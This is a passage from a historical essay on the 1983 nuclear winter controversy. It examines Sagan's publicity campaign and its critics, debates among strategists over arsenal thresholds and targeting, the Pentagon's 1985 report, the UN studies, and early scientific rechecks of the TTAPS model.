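The campaign's most alarming claim, that nuclear war might end the human species, came from a paper by Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan. The TTAPS paper, its companion in the same issue of *Science*, describes in its abstract only a possible "serious threat to human survivors and to other species" from long months of cold, darkness and radiation.

Ehrlich and colleagues (1983) argued in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* that many months of cold, darkness and radiation after a large war could destroy the biological systems that support civilisation, at least in the Northern Hemisphere. They thought the Southern Hemisphere might be affected too, which could make the disruption global. In either case, they wrote, a large fraction of the Earth's species might die out, the human population "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels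 or below", and human extinction "cannot be excluded".

The paper's conclusion set a stricter condition for possible human extinction than its abstract did. According to *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter*, a comment in a conservation journal, the conclusion required that darkness and cold envelop the whole planet and that most of the world's species be at risk of dying out. Nobody could exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "in that event". The abstract's words "in either case" also cover a war whose climatic effects stay in the north.

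The biologists said that extinction could not be excluded, which is compatible with a probability of one in ten or one in a million, and they gave no number. Their argument was also thin. Martin points out that the paper mentions extinction only in its summary and conclusion. The biologists added up hazards without explaining how the last survivors would die. They also started from a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the TTAPS baseline, and applied the column model's land temperatures to the whole globe. They left out obvious ways of coping, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to livestock. Martin's counterexample is Tasmania. It is a Southern Hemisphere island with a modest population, hydroelectric power and many sheep, and anyone who believes in extinction needs to explain what would kill the people there.

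The biologists explained that they chose such a severe war because they wanted decision-makers to know the consequences of the wars most likely to have long-term effects. That is a sensible reason to study the worst case, but many retellings failed to make clear that it was the worst case. *Time* reported that both papers started from 5,000 megatons and that "at best", in Ehrlich's view, small bands of hunters and gatherers would survive in the Southern Hemisphere. The biologists had written only that the population could "conceivably" fall that low.

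*The Cold and the Dark*, the 1984 conference book by Ehrlich and others, gave a fuller version, with both main talks, the panels and the dialogue with Moscow. A London edition also reprinted the two *Science* papers, including their conditions. Later summaries have been less careful. Atomic Archive attributes the sentence about *Homo sapiens* to the TTAPS study. Smithsonian magazine uses an ellipsis to join it to a sentence that is actually from TTAPS, as if both came from one paper. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* mentions extinction right after the effects of "even a limited nuclear exchange", although Ehrlich and colleagues had assumed a war that used most of the strategic arsenals.

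### The complaint and the defence

Reason magazine made the bluntest complaint about the publicity, calling it "very unusual" for anyone to pay for and launch a publicity campaign before a scientific study had appeared. Most scientists, it claimed, would think such an arrangement harmful to honest research and closer to rigging the stock market or to "disguised political purposes". It placed nuclear winter in a line of environmental alarms raised by people who, in its view, had used incomplete science to argue for more government control. The same article nonetheless called the TTAPS study "a brilliant tour-de-force".

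Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, went further in *The National Interest* in 1986, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed a version of the article. He described "the advertising of mere conjecture as hard fact", called the study "worst-case analysis run amok", and claimed that the group had sidestepped peer review. Even some sympathetic scientists were uneasy about the staging. In a note to *The long term biological consequences of nuclear war*, a comment by one of Ehrlich's co-authors, the editor called the Washington conference a "media event", in quotation marks.

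Sagan's defence rested partly on the review in Cambridge and partly on the stakes. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that any numerical measure of extinction must include the people who would never be born. He assumed a steady population, lives of about 100 years and a typical lifetime of ten million years for a successful species. With roughly five billion people alive at a time, that gives 100,000 generations and 500 trillion future people. A war that killed 500 million would take a millionth as many lives. On this reckoning, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as the certainty of such a war, and waiting for better evidence looks reckless.

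The arithmetic is right, given the assumptions, and it is a good argument for studying extinction and warning people about it early. But it doesn't make extinction more probable or justify presenting the possibility as better established than it is. Sagan seems to have seen this difficulty, since he began the same article by writing that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims where less is at stake.

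His supporters could also argue that officials would have ignored a paper in a specialist journal. According to Smithsonian magazine, Sagan believed that science alone would not make the danger real to an administration in which some people thought nuclear war was winnable or at least survivable. There was a precedent in the mid-1970s, when scientists warned that nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer but mounted no great publicity campaign, and the press paid comparatively little attention. Martin, who draws this comparison, adds that the peace movement was weak in those years, so the scientists' restraint was only part of the reason.

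### Were the charges fair?

The charge about the order of events is correct as far as the dates go. For almost eight weeks, most scientists who saw the claims in the press could not examine the assumptions about fuel, smoke and targets behind them. *Time* could report that people at Livermore thought the case might be overstated by a factor of two or three, but its readers could not judge who was right.

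Seitz's stronger claim, that the group avoided peer review, is poorly supported. Scientists had reviewed the draft in April, though the public had no record of that review. *Science* had its own referees, and Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article, which he wrote after the conference, cited the paper as already in press. He had also shown drafts of that article to likely critics, including Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, and the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter.

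The charge of excessive certainty has more to it. Sagan described the same findings in different terms for different readers.

| | *Parade* | *Foreign Affairs* | *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold after a large war | Land temperatures "dropped to minus 25 Celsius" | Severe cold "would follow a nuclear war" | Land temperatures could reach −15 to −25°C |
| Smaller wars | The threshold "is very low" | Much smaller wars "can" trigger many of the effects | The threshold "may be very low" |
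| Human extinction | "a real possibility" | War "imperils all of our descendants" | "cannot be excluded" (Ehrlich and colleagues) |
| State of the evidence | The overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon" | "half a dozen confirmatory calculations" | Estimates are "necessarily imprecise" |

Sagan gave *Parade* readers the cold end of the temperature range in *Science* and exempted only "narrow strips of coastline". With the group's own allowance for the ocean, the low would have been roughly −7 to −11°C inland. Sagan's sentence is defensible because he was reporting what the model had calculated, but few readers of a Sunday supplement would have guessed that the model assumed a planet without oceans.

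Sagan's account of the method was worse. He wrote that the group's job had been to "figure out how the particles spread in longitude and latitude". The column model has no longitude or latitude, and the group assumed that the particles spread evenly.

In *Parade*, Sagan included a caveat that critics tended to overlook. He conceded that nobody can test a nuclear war by experiment and that "conceivably" the group had left out something important and the real effects would be more modest. He then added that further harmful effects were possible and "even likely", because scientists had underestimated nuclear weapons before. They had indeed underestimated fallout and damage to the ozone layer. But some errors in the early model overstated the effects while others understated them, and past surprises about fallout don't show how much soot a burning city produces.

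Sagan's certainty varied within his *Foreign Affairs* article. He wrote that the long-term consequences "could" amount to a climatic catastrophe, but also that the study "demonstrates" that severe cold "would" follow. In a footnote, he thanked Soviet colleagues for confirming the "probable existence" of such a catastrophe. He also wrote that a National Academy of Sciences panel had come to similar conclusions, a year before the panel published its report in December 1984. According to a later volume from the National Academies, the panel called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and thought the outcome about as likely to be milder than its baseline as to be worse. The panel agreed with Sagan that the danger was serious, but it was less certain than his word "demonstrates" implied.

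Sagan was open about his political aim. He asked millions of people to write to Reagan and Andropov, and he argued in *Foreign Affairs* for very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The aim was more disguised at the Washington conference, where the steering committee excluded nuclear strategy from the programme because it would "detract from the central scientific message". Nader then asked from the floor whether a successful first strike would be suicidal for the attacker. Sagan replied that this was a matter of policy and that he did not want to discuss it at length. When pressed, he said that if Nation A made an effective first strike on Nation B, there was an "excellent chance" that Nation A had committed suicide, even if Nation B never retaliated.

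Martin uses this exchange to show how hard it was to separate science from policy. The speakers had chosen their facts for their relevance to policy, and by declining to discuss policy they kept their authority as scientists while the audience drew the intended conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the conference, but it does not affect whether smoke would cool the Earth. Martin himself writes that political use of the cold and dark would not make them any less real.

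### What the publicity gained and cost

The campaign won attention. Fellman recalls that nuclear winter was on front pages around the world for a time before it faded from view. It is harder to say whether the campaign changed what people believed. Powell finds in opinion surveys that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the *Parade* article came out. But the surveys asked about the likelihood of war, and a person can think war less likely and its consequences worse. Martin notes that most people already believed a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone, so Sagan may not have been able to frighten the public much further.

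Historians disagree about the campaign's value. According to Knoblauch, Badash concludes that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. Rubinson sees more influence, especially in the Soviet Union, and thinks Sagan spent too much effort on scientists and officials and too little on the general public. Knoblauch objects that the public campaign was considerable, which is reasonable given the television audiences.

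Badash and Rubinson both describe a loss of trust in Sagan. Rubinson argues that Sagan's barely concealed hatred of the arms race exposed him to attack from Cold War supporters and to criticism from scientists who prized objectivity. Badash writes that people faulted Sagan for strutting on television, which made many scientists uncomfortable. He also quotes the conservative columnist William F. Buckley, who called Sagan "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". Rubinson thinks two of Sagan's biographers passed over the episode as an embarrassment in an otherwise admirable career.

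This evidence concerns Sagan's reputation among people who wrote and talked about him, not how far trust in the finding fell or why. By the time Seitz attacked the campaign in 1986, other climate scientists had published estimates of a milder cooling, so a scientist who lost confidence that year could have been reacting to those estimates as much as to *Parade*.

The best-known testimony is also less reliable than it looks. Seitz quoted several eminent scientists as privately scornful of the TTAPS work, and Martin wrote to them to check. Seitz had quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson as calling it "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", but Dyson did not believe he had ever said so. Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was accurate. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter humbug. The TTAPS group had told the *Wall Street Journal* that Victor Weisskopf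 of MIT forcefully denied saying that the science was terrible but the psychology perhaps good. Weisskopf told Martin that he did not remember the remark but might have called the science "unreliable". He still thought that word was right, and also that the work had made nuclear winter "rather plausible".

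## How did strategists and governments respond?

Sagan had been reluctant to discuss strategy at the Washington conference. That winter he discussed it at length in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal with many readers in government. The argument of his article has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A nuclear war could wreck the world's climate once the number of explosions passes a threshold, very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.
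2. The United States and the Soviet Union have about 18,000 strategic warheads.
3. While the arsenals stay above the threshold, an accident, a miscalculation or a reckless leader could start a war that crosses it.
4. About a thousand warheads would still be enough to deter an attack.
5. The nuclear powers should therefore cut their combined arsenals to below the threshold, a reduction of more than 90 percent.

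Sagan wanted such deep cuts so that the catastrophe could not happen, "independent of the vicissitudes of leaders, institutions and machines". He argued that the remaining weapons would still deter an attack, because in the 1950s and 1960s people had regarded arsenals of about this size as enough to destroy either superpower. He counted warheads because even a small one can set a city on fire. By that count, the United States passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

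The threshold was the weakest part of the argument. Sagan put it at about 100 million tonnes of smoke, released nearly all at once, and thought that a few hundred explosions over cities might produce that much. In the group's 100-megaton attack, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each produced about 135 million tonnes, so in proportion about 740 warheads would reach the threshold, well within Sagan's range. But that much smoke depends on the group's changed assumptions about city centres. With the baseline values, the same attack produces about 14 million tonnes, and reaching the threshold would take more than 7,000 warheads. The superpowers had more than twice that many, so there was still a case for cuts, but the necessary reduction falls from over 90 percent to about 60 percent.

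Sagan thought that uncertainty about how many warheads could trigger a nuclear winter was a reason to cut arsenals below the lowest estimate. That is sensible if deep cuts carry no dangers of their own, but his critics thought they did.

### Fewer warheads or different targets?

Strategists replied that the threshold for nuclear winter depended more on targets than on the number of weapons. Sagan had partly conceded this, estimating that severe climatic effects would take 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield explosions at missile silos but only a few hundred over cities. He also warned that his threshold applied only to roughly the existing mix of yields. A government could therefore try to reduce the danger by changing its weapons and targets while keeping a large arsenal.

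Albert Wohlstetter, who had read a draft of Sagan's article, made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in 1985. According to *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic*, a sympathetic column in the *Los Angeles Times*, he found the scientific proof still sketchy and some of the assumed war scenarios extravagant. One Swedish study assumed that bombs would fall on Jakarta, Bombay and New Delhi, where neither superpower had forces. He did not really dispute that enough warheads on enough flammable targets could freeze much of the world, but he objected to how Sagan's allies used the finding.

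Many people believed that the threat of annihilation kept the peace. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each side deters the other by threatening to destroy its cities, and nuclear winter seemed to make that threat complete. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought that threatening tens of millions of civilians was immoral and would fail as a deterrent. He argued that a nuclear war would most likely begin with a few strikes on airfields or troops by a side losing a conventional war. Soviet planners who took nuclear winter seriously could design such an attack with small, accurate weapons that raised little smoke. An American president with only large weapons would then have to choose between surrender and a massive reply that might cause nuclear winter. Wohlstetter wanted the president to have small nuclear weapons and precise conventional ones as well.

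Wohlstetter's plan is a good reply to anyone who expects nuclear winter to deter every nuclear attack, because an attack that starts few fires would not have that effect on the climate. It answers the case for deep cuts in arsenals only if a nuclear war can stay small. The plan needs both sides to keep choosing their targets carefully while they lose forces and communications, which Sagan thought almost impossible. Neither man could cite a past nuclear war as evidence that one would stay limited or escalate.

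Lower yields alone would not be enough to prevent a nuclear winter. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* column, feared that planners would respond to nuclear winter by changing their targets and building only warheads of less than 100 kilotons. But the 100-megaton attack, the group's main evidence that a small war could be disastrous, used warheads of just that size. Small warheads help if they are accurate enough to let the attacker avoid cities, but they still start fires if they explode over one.

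In *Nuclear winter: implications for U.S. and Soviet nuclear strategy*, Philip Romero (1984) of the RAND Corporation worked through the military consequences without judging the science. He expected planners to adapt gradually. They would soon stop assigning reserve forces to attack cities, and would make each phase of a war much smaller so that the war lasted longer. Later they might move their forces to take advantage of nuclear winter. One way, which Sagan had described, was to put missiles in cities and forests so that any attack on them would start the fires that cause it. In the long run, Romero thought, low-yield warheads that burrow into the ground could make it possible to fight a nuclear war without causing a nuclear winter.

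Romero also observed that many of these changes were already under way for other reasons. His colleague J. J. Gertler expected larger changes. In *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (1985), Gertler argued that the distinction between tactical weapons and larger ones would disappear, and that governments might rely more on advanced conventional arms and on enhanced-radiation weapons, which kill more by radiation and less by blast and heat. Both papers are forecasts from a RAND series that did not require rigorous peer review. Romero's forecast was the safer one, because planners who already wanted smaller and more accurate weapons could now cite the climate as another reason for them.

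Sagan took the burrowing warhead seriously. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres underground digs a crater about 60 metres across, so a warhead landing within about 35 metres of a silo would have a good chance of destroying it. Several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter. But he called these warheads "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", because they would let a country attack first without the risk of nuclear winter. The enemy would notice, and its surviving submarines could still burn cities in reply with their old weapons. He could accept burrowing warheads only after both sides had cut their ordinary warheads below the threshold.

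He was equally doubtful about treaties on yields and targets. A ban on warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons would protect the ozone layer but do nothing about smoke. A promise to spare cities would address the smoke, but nobody could verify it, because a missile's owners could enter a city's coordinates an hour after inspectors had checked its guidance system. He allowed that such a promise might still have some symbolic value if both sides saw that sparing cities was in their own interest.

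### The risks of small arsenals

Advocates of deep cuts had to address cheating, because hidden warheads would matter more as arsenals shrank. A superpower that hid 250 strategic warheads would add less than 3 percent to a declared force of 9,000, but it would double its force if both sides had agreed to keep only 250. Scouras and colleagues report that officials readily dismissed disarmament and very large cuts as impractical, or even dangerous, unless every nuclear state took part and there were ironclad ways to check compliance.

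Sagan answered that satellites and similar means could verify at least the early and middle stages of the cuts. For the later stages, he mentioned additional safeguards and careful "fine tuning" but did not describe them. He also recognised that Britain, France and China would have to join in. On his scale, France's planned increases alone would bring its arsenal close to the threshold for nuclear winter or above it. His answer is reasonable for a 50 percent cut but thin for a 95 percent cut, where the objection is strongest.

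Scouras and colleagues also argue that a government that relies on threatening cities will give up those targets last, so cutting the number of warheads may do less for the climate than one would expect from the totals. The government might also put larger warheads on its remaining missiles. Sagan's own figures support this concern. If a few hundred explosions over cities are enough to cause the catastrophe, then a deterrent of a few hundred warheads, all aimed at cities, is right at the threshold. Wohlstetter's moral objection also applies, because so small a force deters mainly by threatening civilians.

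Critics also asked what would stop an attacker from striking just below the threshold, so that any retaliation would cross it. Sagan replied that such a strike could not disarm a superpower. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, along with bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. An attacker needs two or three warheads for each target, so a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, which is above the threshold. Anything smaller would leave most of the victim's forces intact and its leaders with a strong motive to retaliate. They could also wait some months for the smoke to clear before doing so.

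That answer works only while the arsenals are large, as Sagan admitted. Once they had shrunk, an attacker could destroy nearly all the remaining silos without coming near the threshold, so neither side could count on the fear of nuclear winter to prevent a first strike. Sagan called this vulnerability "a new source of reluctance" to disarm. He proposed that both sides keep weapons that no first strike could reach, such as missiles on submarines, and that each might even help the other to do so. Strategists had already relied on this form of deterrence for twenty years.

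### Self-assured destruction

Sagan thought that while arsenals stayed large, the fear of nuclear winter should do much to deter a first strike. He had told the Washington conference that a successful first strike could be suicidal even without retaliation, because winds would carry the smoke to the attacker's own country in perhaps ten days.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist, and Toon revived the argument in 2012 under the name "self-assured destruction", a play on mutual assured destruction, because the attack would destroy the attacker even if the enemy did not retaliate. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), an Arms Control Association article, traces the idea back to Sagan and explains that its supporters think it makes a first strike less credible as a national policy. They have some reason to think so, because no missile shield or surprise attack can protect the attacker's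 harvest if the soot from burning cities spreads around the world and stays in the atmosphere for years.

But the argument deters only leaders who believe it. Let $G$ be what a leader hopes to gain from a successful first strike, $L$ what the country would lose in a nuclear winter, and $p$ the leader's own estimate of the chance that one would follow. Leaving retaliation aside, the strike looks worthwhile when

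$$G > pL$$

The formula uses a leader's estimate of the probability, $p$, rather than the true probability. A leader who thinks the models are propaganda sets $p$ near zero, so the prospect of climate damage will not prevent an attack, but the damage will still follow. Sagan knew this. He remarked that a doomsday machine is useless if the adversary doesn't know about it, and he hoped that the prominence of the scientists involved would solve the problem.

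Wohlstetter worried, according to the *Los Angeles Times* column, that if American leaders believed in nuclear winter and Soviet leaders did not, only the Americans would hold back. The problem was worse for NATO, which depended on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet army overran Western Europe. The prospect of nuclear winter weakens any threat to strike first, including one meant to rescue an ally, because a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would ruin the United States.

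Scouras and colleagues add that a government which publicised the danger might appear less willing to use its weapons. They also doubt that fear of a ruined climate adds much to deterrence, since the immediate effects of retaliation should already deter any rational leader. This is right about an attacker who expects retaliation, but self-assured destruction matters for one who thinks a first strike could prevent it. Such an attacker is presumably also more willing than most to believe that the smoke would do little harm. Self-assured destruction also depends on cities burning, so an attacker with accurate weapons and isolated targets could accept all the climate science and still conclude that its own strike would not cause a nuclear winter.

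### The Pentagon's report to Congress

Congress held a hearing in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published their paper, and further hearings on nuclear winter in September 1984 and March 1985. It also ordered the Secretary of Defense to review the science, evaluate what it meant for nuclear weapons, arms control and civil defence, and explain how policy would take the results into account.

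Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger submitted his answer, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, in March 1985. Weinberger (1985) accepted that smoke and dust from a major attack could spread and cool the ground, but not that anyone could yet calculate the size of the effect. He quoted a Pentagon advisory panel which found that existing knowledge could not rule out either months of freezing or no long-term effect at all. The National Academies had been nearly as frank about the uncertainty a few months earlier, though they emphasized the danger more.

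Weinberger then concluded that the issue could "only strengthen the basic imperative" of American policy, which was to prevent nuclear war. He divided that policy into deterrence, arms control and missile defence, and found all three sound. He proposed no new measure to deal with the climate, saying that too little was known to design one.

He wrote in his preface that other global effects of nuclear weapons had come up before, and that each time the government had concluded its basic policy would be right even if the effect was very widespread and very severe. On that reasoning, no temperature the scientists calculated could have changed the conclusion. The position is defensible if one believes that strong deterrence is the only way to prevent a nuclear war, because the case for deterrence then grows with the harm a war would do. But Congress had asked for an evaluation, and the report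 reads more like a defence of decisions already taken.

The defence was good on some points. Weinberger noted that in about twenty years the United States had cut the number of its nuclear weapons by some 30 percent and their total yield by nearly a factor of four, as accuracy improved. More accurate weapons and burrowing warheads could limit fires further. To show why the details needed work, he explained that exploding a warhead closer to the ground would set fire to a smaller area but produce more fallout.

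Weinberger was less convincing about cities. Some of the studies had assumed attacks on them, and he objected that American strategy "consciously does not target population". But the same report requires American forces to threaten the "military, political and economic assets" that Soviet leaders valued most, and many of those are in or near cities. An attack on a refinery would probably burn the surrounding neighbourhood too, even if the planners did not intend to harm its residents.

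The administration was also promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to develop defences that could shoot down nuclear missiles. Reagan accepted that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive (2022), and Scouras and colleagues record that he used the prospect to justify the programme. Weinberger claimed that even a single layer of defence might protect the atmosphere better than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. This comparison favoured missile defence partly because he expected little from negotiations. The administration had proposed cutting ballistic-missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000 on each side, but the total of 10,000 would still be five times the top of Sagan's range.

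Sagan had answered the case for missile defence before Weinberger made it. Optimistic experts thought that 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles would get through, and most competent estimates ranged from 50 to 99 percent. If both sides fired all their warheads, 18,000 in total, 5 percent getting through would mean 900 explosions and 30 percent would mean 5,400. Even 900 is within Sagan's threshold range for nuclear winter. An attacker could also set its warheads to explode when intercepted, and some would explode low enough to light fires. A much smaller attack or a much better defence would change the result, so Weinberger's claim was possible in principle, but nobody expected a working system for at least two decades.

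Weinberger reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency thought it impractical to change its civil defence plans until scientists knew more. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* that a separate study for the Pentagon, which did not represent official policy, questioned whether those plans would be of much use in a long winter. The agency had "not gone into the long-range implications", a spokesman for it told the newspaper.

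Congress was not satisfied and asked for the report again in 1986. Meanwhile, other parts of the government had kept studying the problem. A Defense Nuclear Agency briefing in February 1984 had included a chart of the "atmospheric trauma" that smoke would cause, and in 1988 an interagency study projected severe disruption of food production and distribution, according to the National Security Archive. Officials took the risk seriously enough to study it for years, but they did not change weapons policy.

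### Did nuclear winter help to bring about arms cuts?

The superpowers cut their arsenals heavily after the mid-1980s, and some nuclear winter scientists have claimed part of the credit. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" of a significant effect on arms reductions in either country. They consider the claim that nuclear winter was a major factor in ending the Cold War particularly speculative.

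The American evidence goes against the claim that climate science influenced arms reductions. Weinberger wrote that the administration had begun its policies, including its proposals for arms reductions, before the climatic effects were under investigation. He had a motive to say this, because he wanted to show that nothing needed to change, but the proposals had already been made and their main justification was military. If a later agreement resembled them, that would not be evidence that climate science had influenced it.

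The effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge. At a congressional hearing in 1984, the political scientist Leon Goure testified that the only policy conclusion Soviet sources drew from nuclear winter was that war must be prevented and the United States should therefore accept all Soviet arms control proposals. According to Scouras and colleagues, he saw no public sign of any influence on Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* records that American intelligence agencies agreed. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had reportedly been briefed, and other senior leaders knew about the research. But the agencies expected that the research alone would not change Soviet nuclear weapons policy, because the evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no response to nuclear winter in American weapons programmes.

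Weinberger complained that the Soviet Union had shown Washington no sign that it thought nuclear winter should affect its strategy or forces. Each government could treat the other's inaction as a reason to continue as before. Agreement between American and Soviet scientists, which Sagan had counted on, did not change this.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, later described the research as a spur to action. His account deserves some weight, but it is a recollection, and he had several other pressing reasons to want fewer weapons, including their cost. Records of Soviet leaders changing a negotiating position because of a climate study would be much better evidence. Without such records, the evidence supports only the claim that nuclear winter may have made cuts easier to defend for people who already wanted them.

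The idea of nuclear winter has probably had a clearer effect on countries without nuclear weapons. *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter*, an essay in *Resources*, points out that some of their governments may have thought a nuclear war would devastate only the industrial world. For them, the prospect that a distant war could threaten their own survival through crop failure was new. Sagan had suggested that diplomatic and economic pressure from such countries on the nuclear powers could be "at least marginally significant". According to Ross, the prospect of severe climatic disruption was an important part of the case for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. No nuclear power has joined the treaty, so it has had no effect on arsenals so far.

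### Why governments lost interest

Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War in 1991. A large nuclear war then seemed very unlikely, arsenals were shrinking, and governments had other uses for their research money. Scouras and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a full explanation, because the danger of nuclear war has since risen again without a matching revival of interest. India and Pakistan have enlarged their arsenals, North Korea has built its own, and Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine.

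The timing also suggests that interest in nuclear winter declined for some reason besides the end of the Cold War. In the same count, publications on the subject peaked soon after the TTAPS paper and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The count covers research and selected policy papers, so it measures government attention only indirectly.

Scouras and colleagues offer three other explanations. First, nobody could agree on what to do, since the drastic remedies looked unrealistic and officials worried that even changing targets might weaken deterrence. Second, the science remained uncertain, partly because other climate scientists had begun to publish milder results, and officials who disliked the remedies found it convenient to emphasise that uncertainty. Third, the subject had been political from the start. Scientists who predicted the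 worst effects often already favoured disarmament, which gave officials an excuse to ignore them, although Scouras and colleagues reject the idea that the science was purely political.

These causes probably worked together. Governments will act on an uncertain warning if the remedy is easy, but they want overwhelming evidence before accepting a drastic one. The warning of nuclear winter was uncertain, and its remedy was among the hardest for a nuclear power to accept. Sagan had tied the warning to the remedy, so an official who could not accept a 90 percent cut in the arsenal had little reason to study the smoke further. Romero was right when he predicted in 1984 that new studies would both confirm and contradict the original findings without necessarily settling the issue, and that the political atmosphere might obstruct sober consideration of policy.

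Scouras and colleagues suggest cheaper measures, such as stockpiling food and seed, planning for recovery, and reviewing targets, yields and the height of explosions. A food reserve would be useful after a large volcanic eruption too, and it hardly threatens deterrence. They also point out that nuclear powers are legally required to avoid harm to civilians grossly out of proportion to a military aim, which is difficult without estimating the harm. They found no public sign of interest from any nuclear power other than the United States. There, Congress ordered a new study in a defence law for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The reviewers thought the order reflected the concern of a few members more than of Congress as a whole.

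### The United Nations studies

The United Nations took up nuclear winter during the first dispute. The General Assembly passed resolutions on it in December 1985 and December 1986, and the UN published a *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War* in 1988. It did not commission another for more than three decades.

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to set up an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (UNODA, 2025), the panel is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, locally, regionally and globally, over the following days, weeks and decades. Its subjects include the climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. The panel will also identify what still needs research.

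The panel has 21 places. Governments, scientific institutions and individual scientists could put forward names until 1 March 2025, and the Secretary-General makes the appointments. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Each needs a doctorate, at least ten years of experience and a record of peer-reviewed work in one of seven fields. These include atmospheric science, nuclear and radiation studies, agriculture, medicine and the social sciences, a much wider range than the five scientists who published in 1983 could cover. UNODA expects the panel to hear from international organisations, civil society and affected communities.

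The UN panel's mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war but not what governments should do about their weapons. The organisers of the 1983 conference tried to set the same limit, but they kept to it only until someone in the audience asked an awkward question. The panel may find it easier, since nobody has asked it to recommend a number of warheads. Readers will still want to know what its findings mean for policy, and others have already started to work on that. In June 2026 Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, helped to run a workshop in Stockholm for scientists, lawyers and policymakers. In the resulting collection of papers, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), Pugwash describes the UN panel's work as still in progress and calls for a parallel effort to bring the results into policy. The panel members' terms run until October 2027,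 and Ross expects their report that year.

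## What did physicists and climate scientists find when they checked it?

Scientists who checked the TTAPS result between 1984 and 1990 confirmed its main claim, that thick smoke over a continent would cool the land within days, but found that its column model, which left out winds and oceans, had overestimated the cooling. In models that included them, the average cooling over land in northern mid-latitudes was roughly 10 to 20°C in summer and only a few degrees in winter. They also found that sunlight would lift soot above the rain, so this milder cooling could last longer. The amount of soot was still very uncertain in 1990, when estimates for a full-scale war ranged from 20 to 290 Tg.

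Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, reviewed the early tests for the US Air Force. They visited four research centres in March 1984 and found general agreement that the researchers had been "very responsible in making their calculations", given how little data they had. They also warned that even scientists who strive for objectivity may believe what they want to believe.

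### Singer, Teller and Seitz

The physicist S. Fred Singer published the first criticism that the Air Force reviewers noticed, in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 1984, and followed it with letters to *Nature* and *Science*. Most of his points concerned infrared trapping. He argued that smoke, gases and water vapour from the fires would all keep heat near the ground, so "one cannot be sure of even the sign of the temperature change". He also argued that smoke particles would clump together into larger ones, which block less sunlight and more infrared.

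A simple model in Levi and Rothman's review helps to show when Singer would be right. Sunlight arrives at 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. A layer of greenhouse gases lets sunlight through, apart from the 30 percent that it reflects, and absorbs all infrared. A surface at temperature $T$ (in kelvins) radiates

$$F = \sigma T^4, \qquad \sigma = 5.67 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{W m}^{-2}\,\text{K}^{-4}$$

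Without smoke, the ground absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square meter. The gas layer has to radiate 238 watts to space, so it also radiates 238 watts down to the ground. The ground therefore absorbs 476 watts in total, and it has to be at 303 K, or 30°C, to radiate that much away.

Smoke that absorbs all the sunlight cools the ground in this model, by an amount that depends on the smoke's height. If the smoke is above the gases, it absorbs 340 watts and radiates half of that downward. The ground then receives 170 watts and settles at 234 K, or −39°C, which is 69°C colder than without smoke. If the smoke is below the gases, they trap its heat. The ground then receives 119 watts from the smoke and 238 from the gases, and it settles at 282 K, or 9°C, a drop of 21°C. The real Earth would cool much less, because it has oceans and the smoke would clear, but the model shows why height matters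 so much. Levi and Rothman add that thin, low smoke might warm the surface slightly, so Singer was right about that case.

Stephen Schneider, Starley Thompson and Curt Covey of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) answered Singer's other points. They argued that the fires would release far too little greenhouse gas to offset the cooling, and that the effect of the extra water vapour would fall to a hundredth of its initial strength as the vapour spread over the hemisphere. Singer had calculated that smouldering fires could release 50 watts per square metre. That may be true of burning ground, but the average over the land between 30 and 70°N was about 1 watt per square metre, compared with a loss of 200 to 300 watts of sunlight. However, the early three-dimensional models left out the infrared effects of smoke. When modellers included them, the surface was 6 or 7°C warmer,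 a large correction in the direction Singer had predicted.

Singer also expected rain to clear the smoke sooner, because a sun-heated layer of soot would churn and form clouds. Edward Teller raised the same question in *Nature* in August 1984. He cited only one forest fire, where the cloud on top of the smoke held fewer of the smallest particles. Teller also doubted the estimates of soot from burning petroleum. Although he was known as an opponent of the theory, he conceded that nobody had excluded a severe climatic change, which he called "dubious rather than robust."

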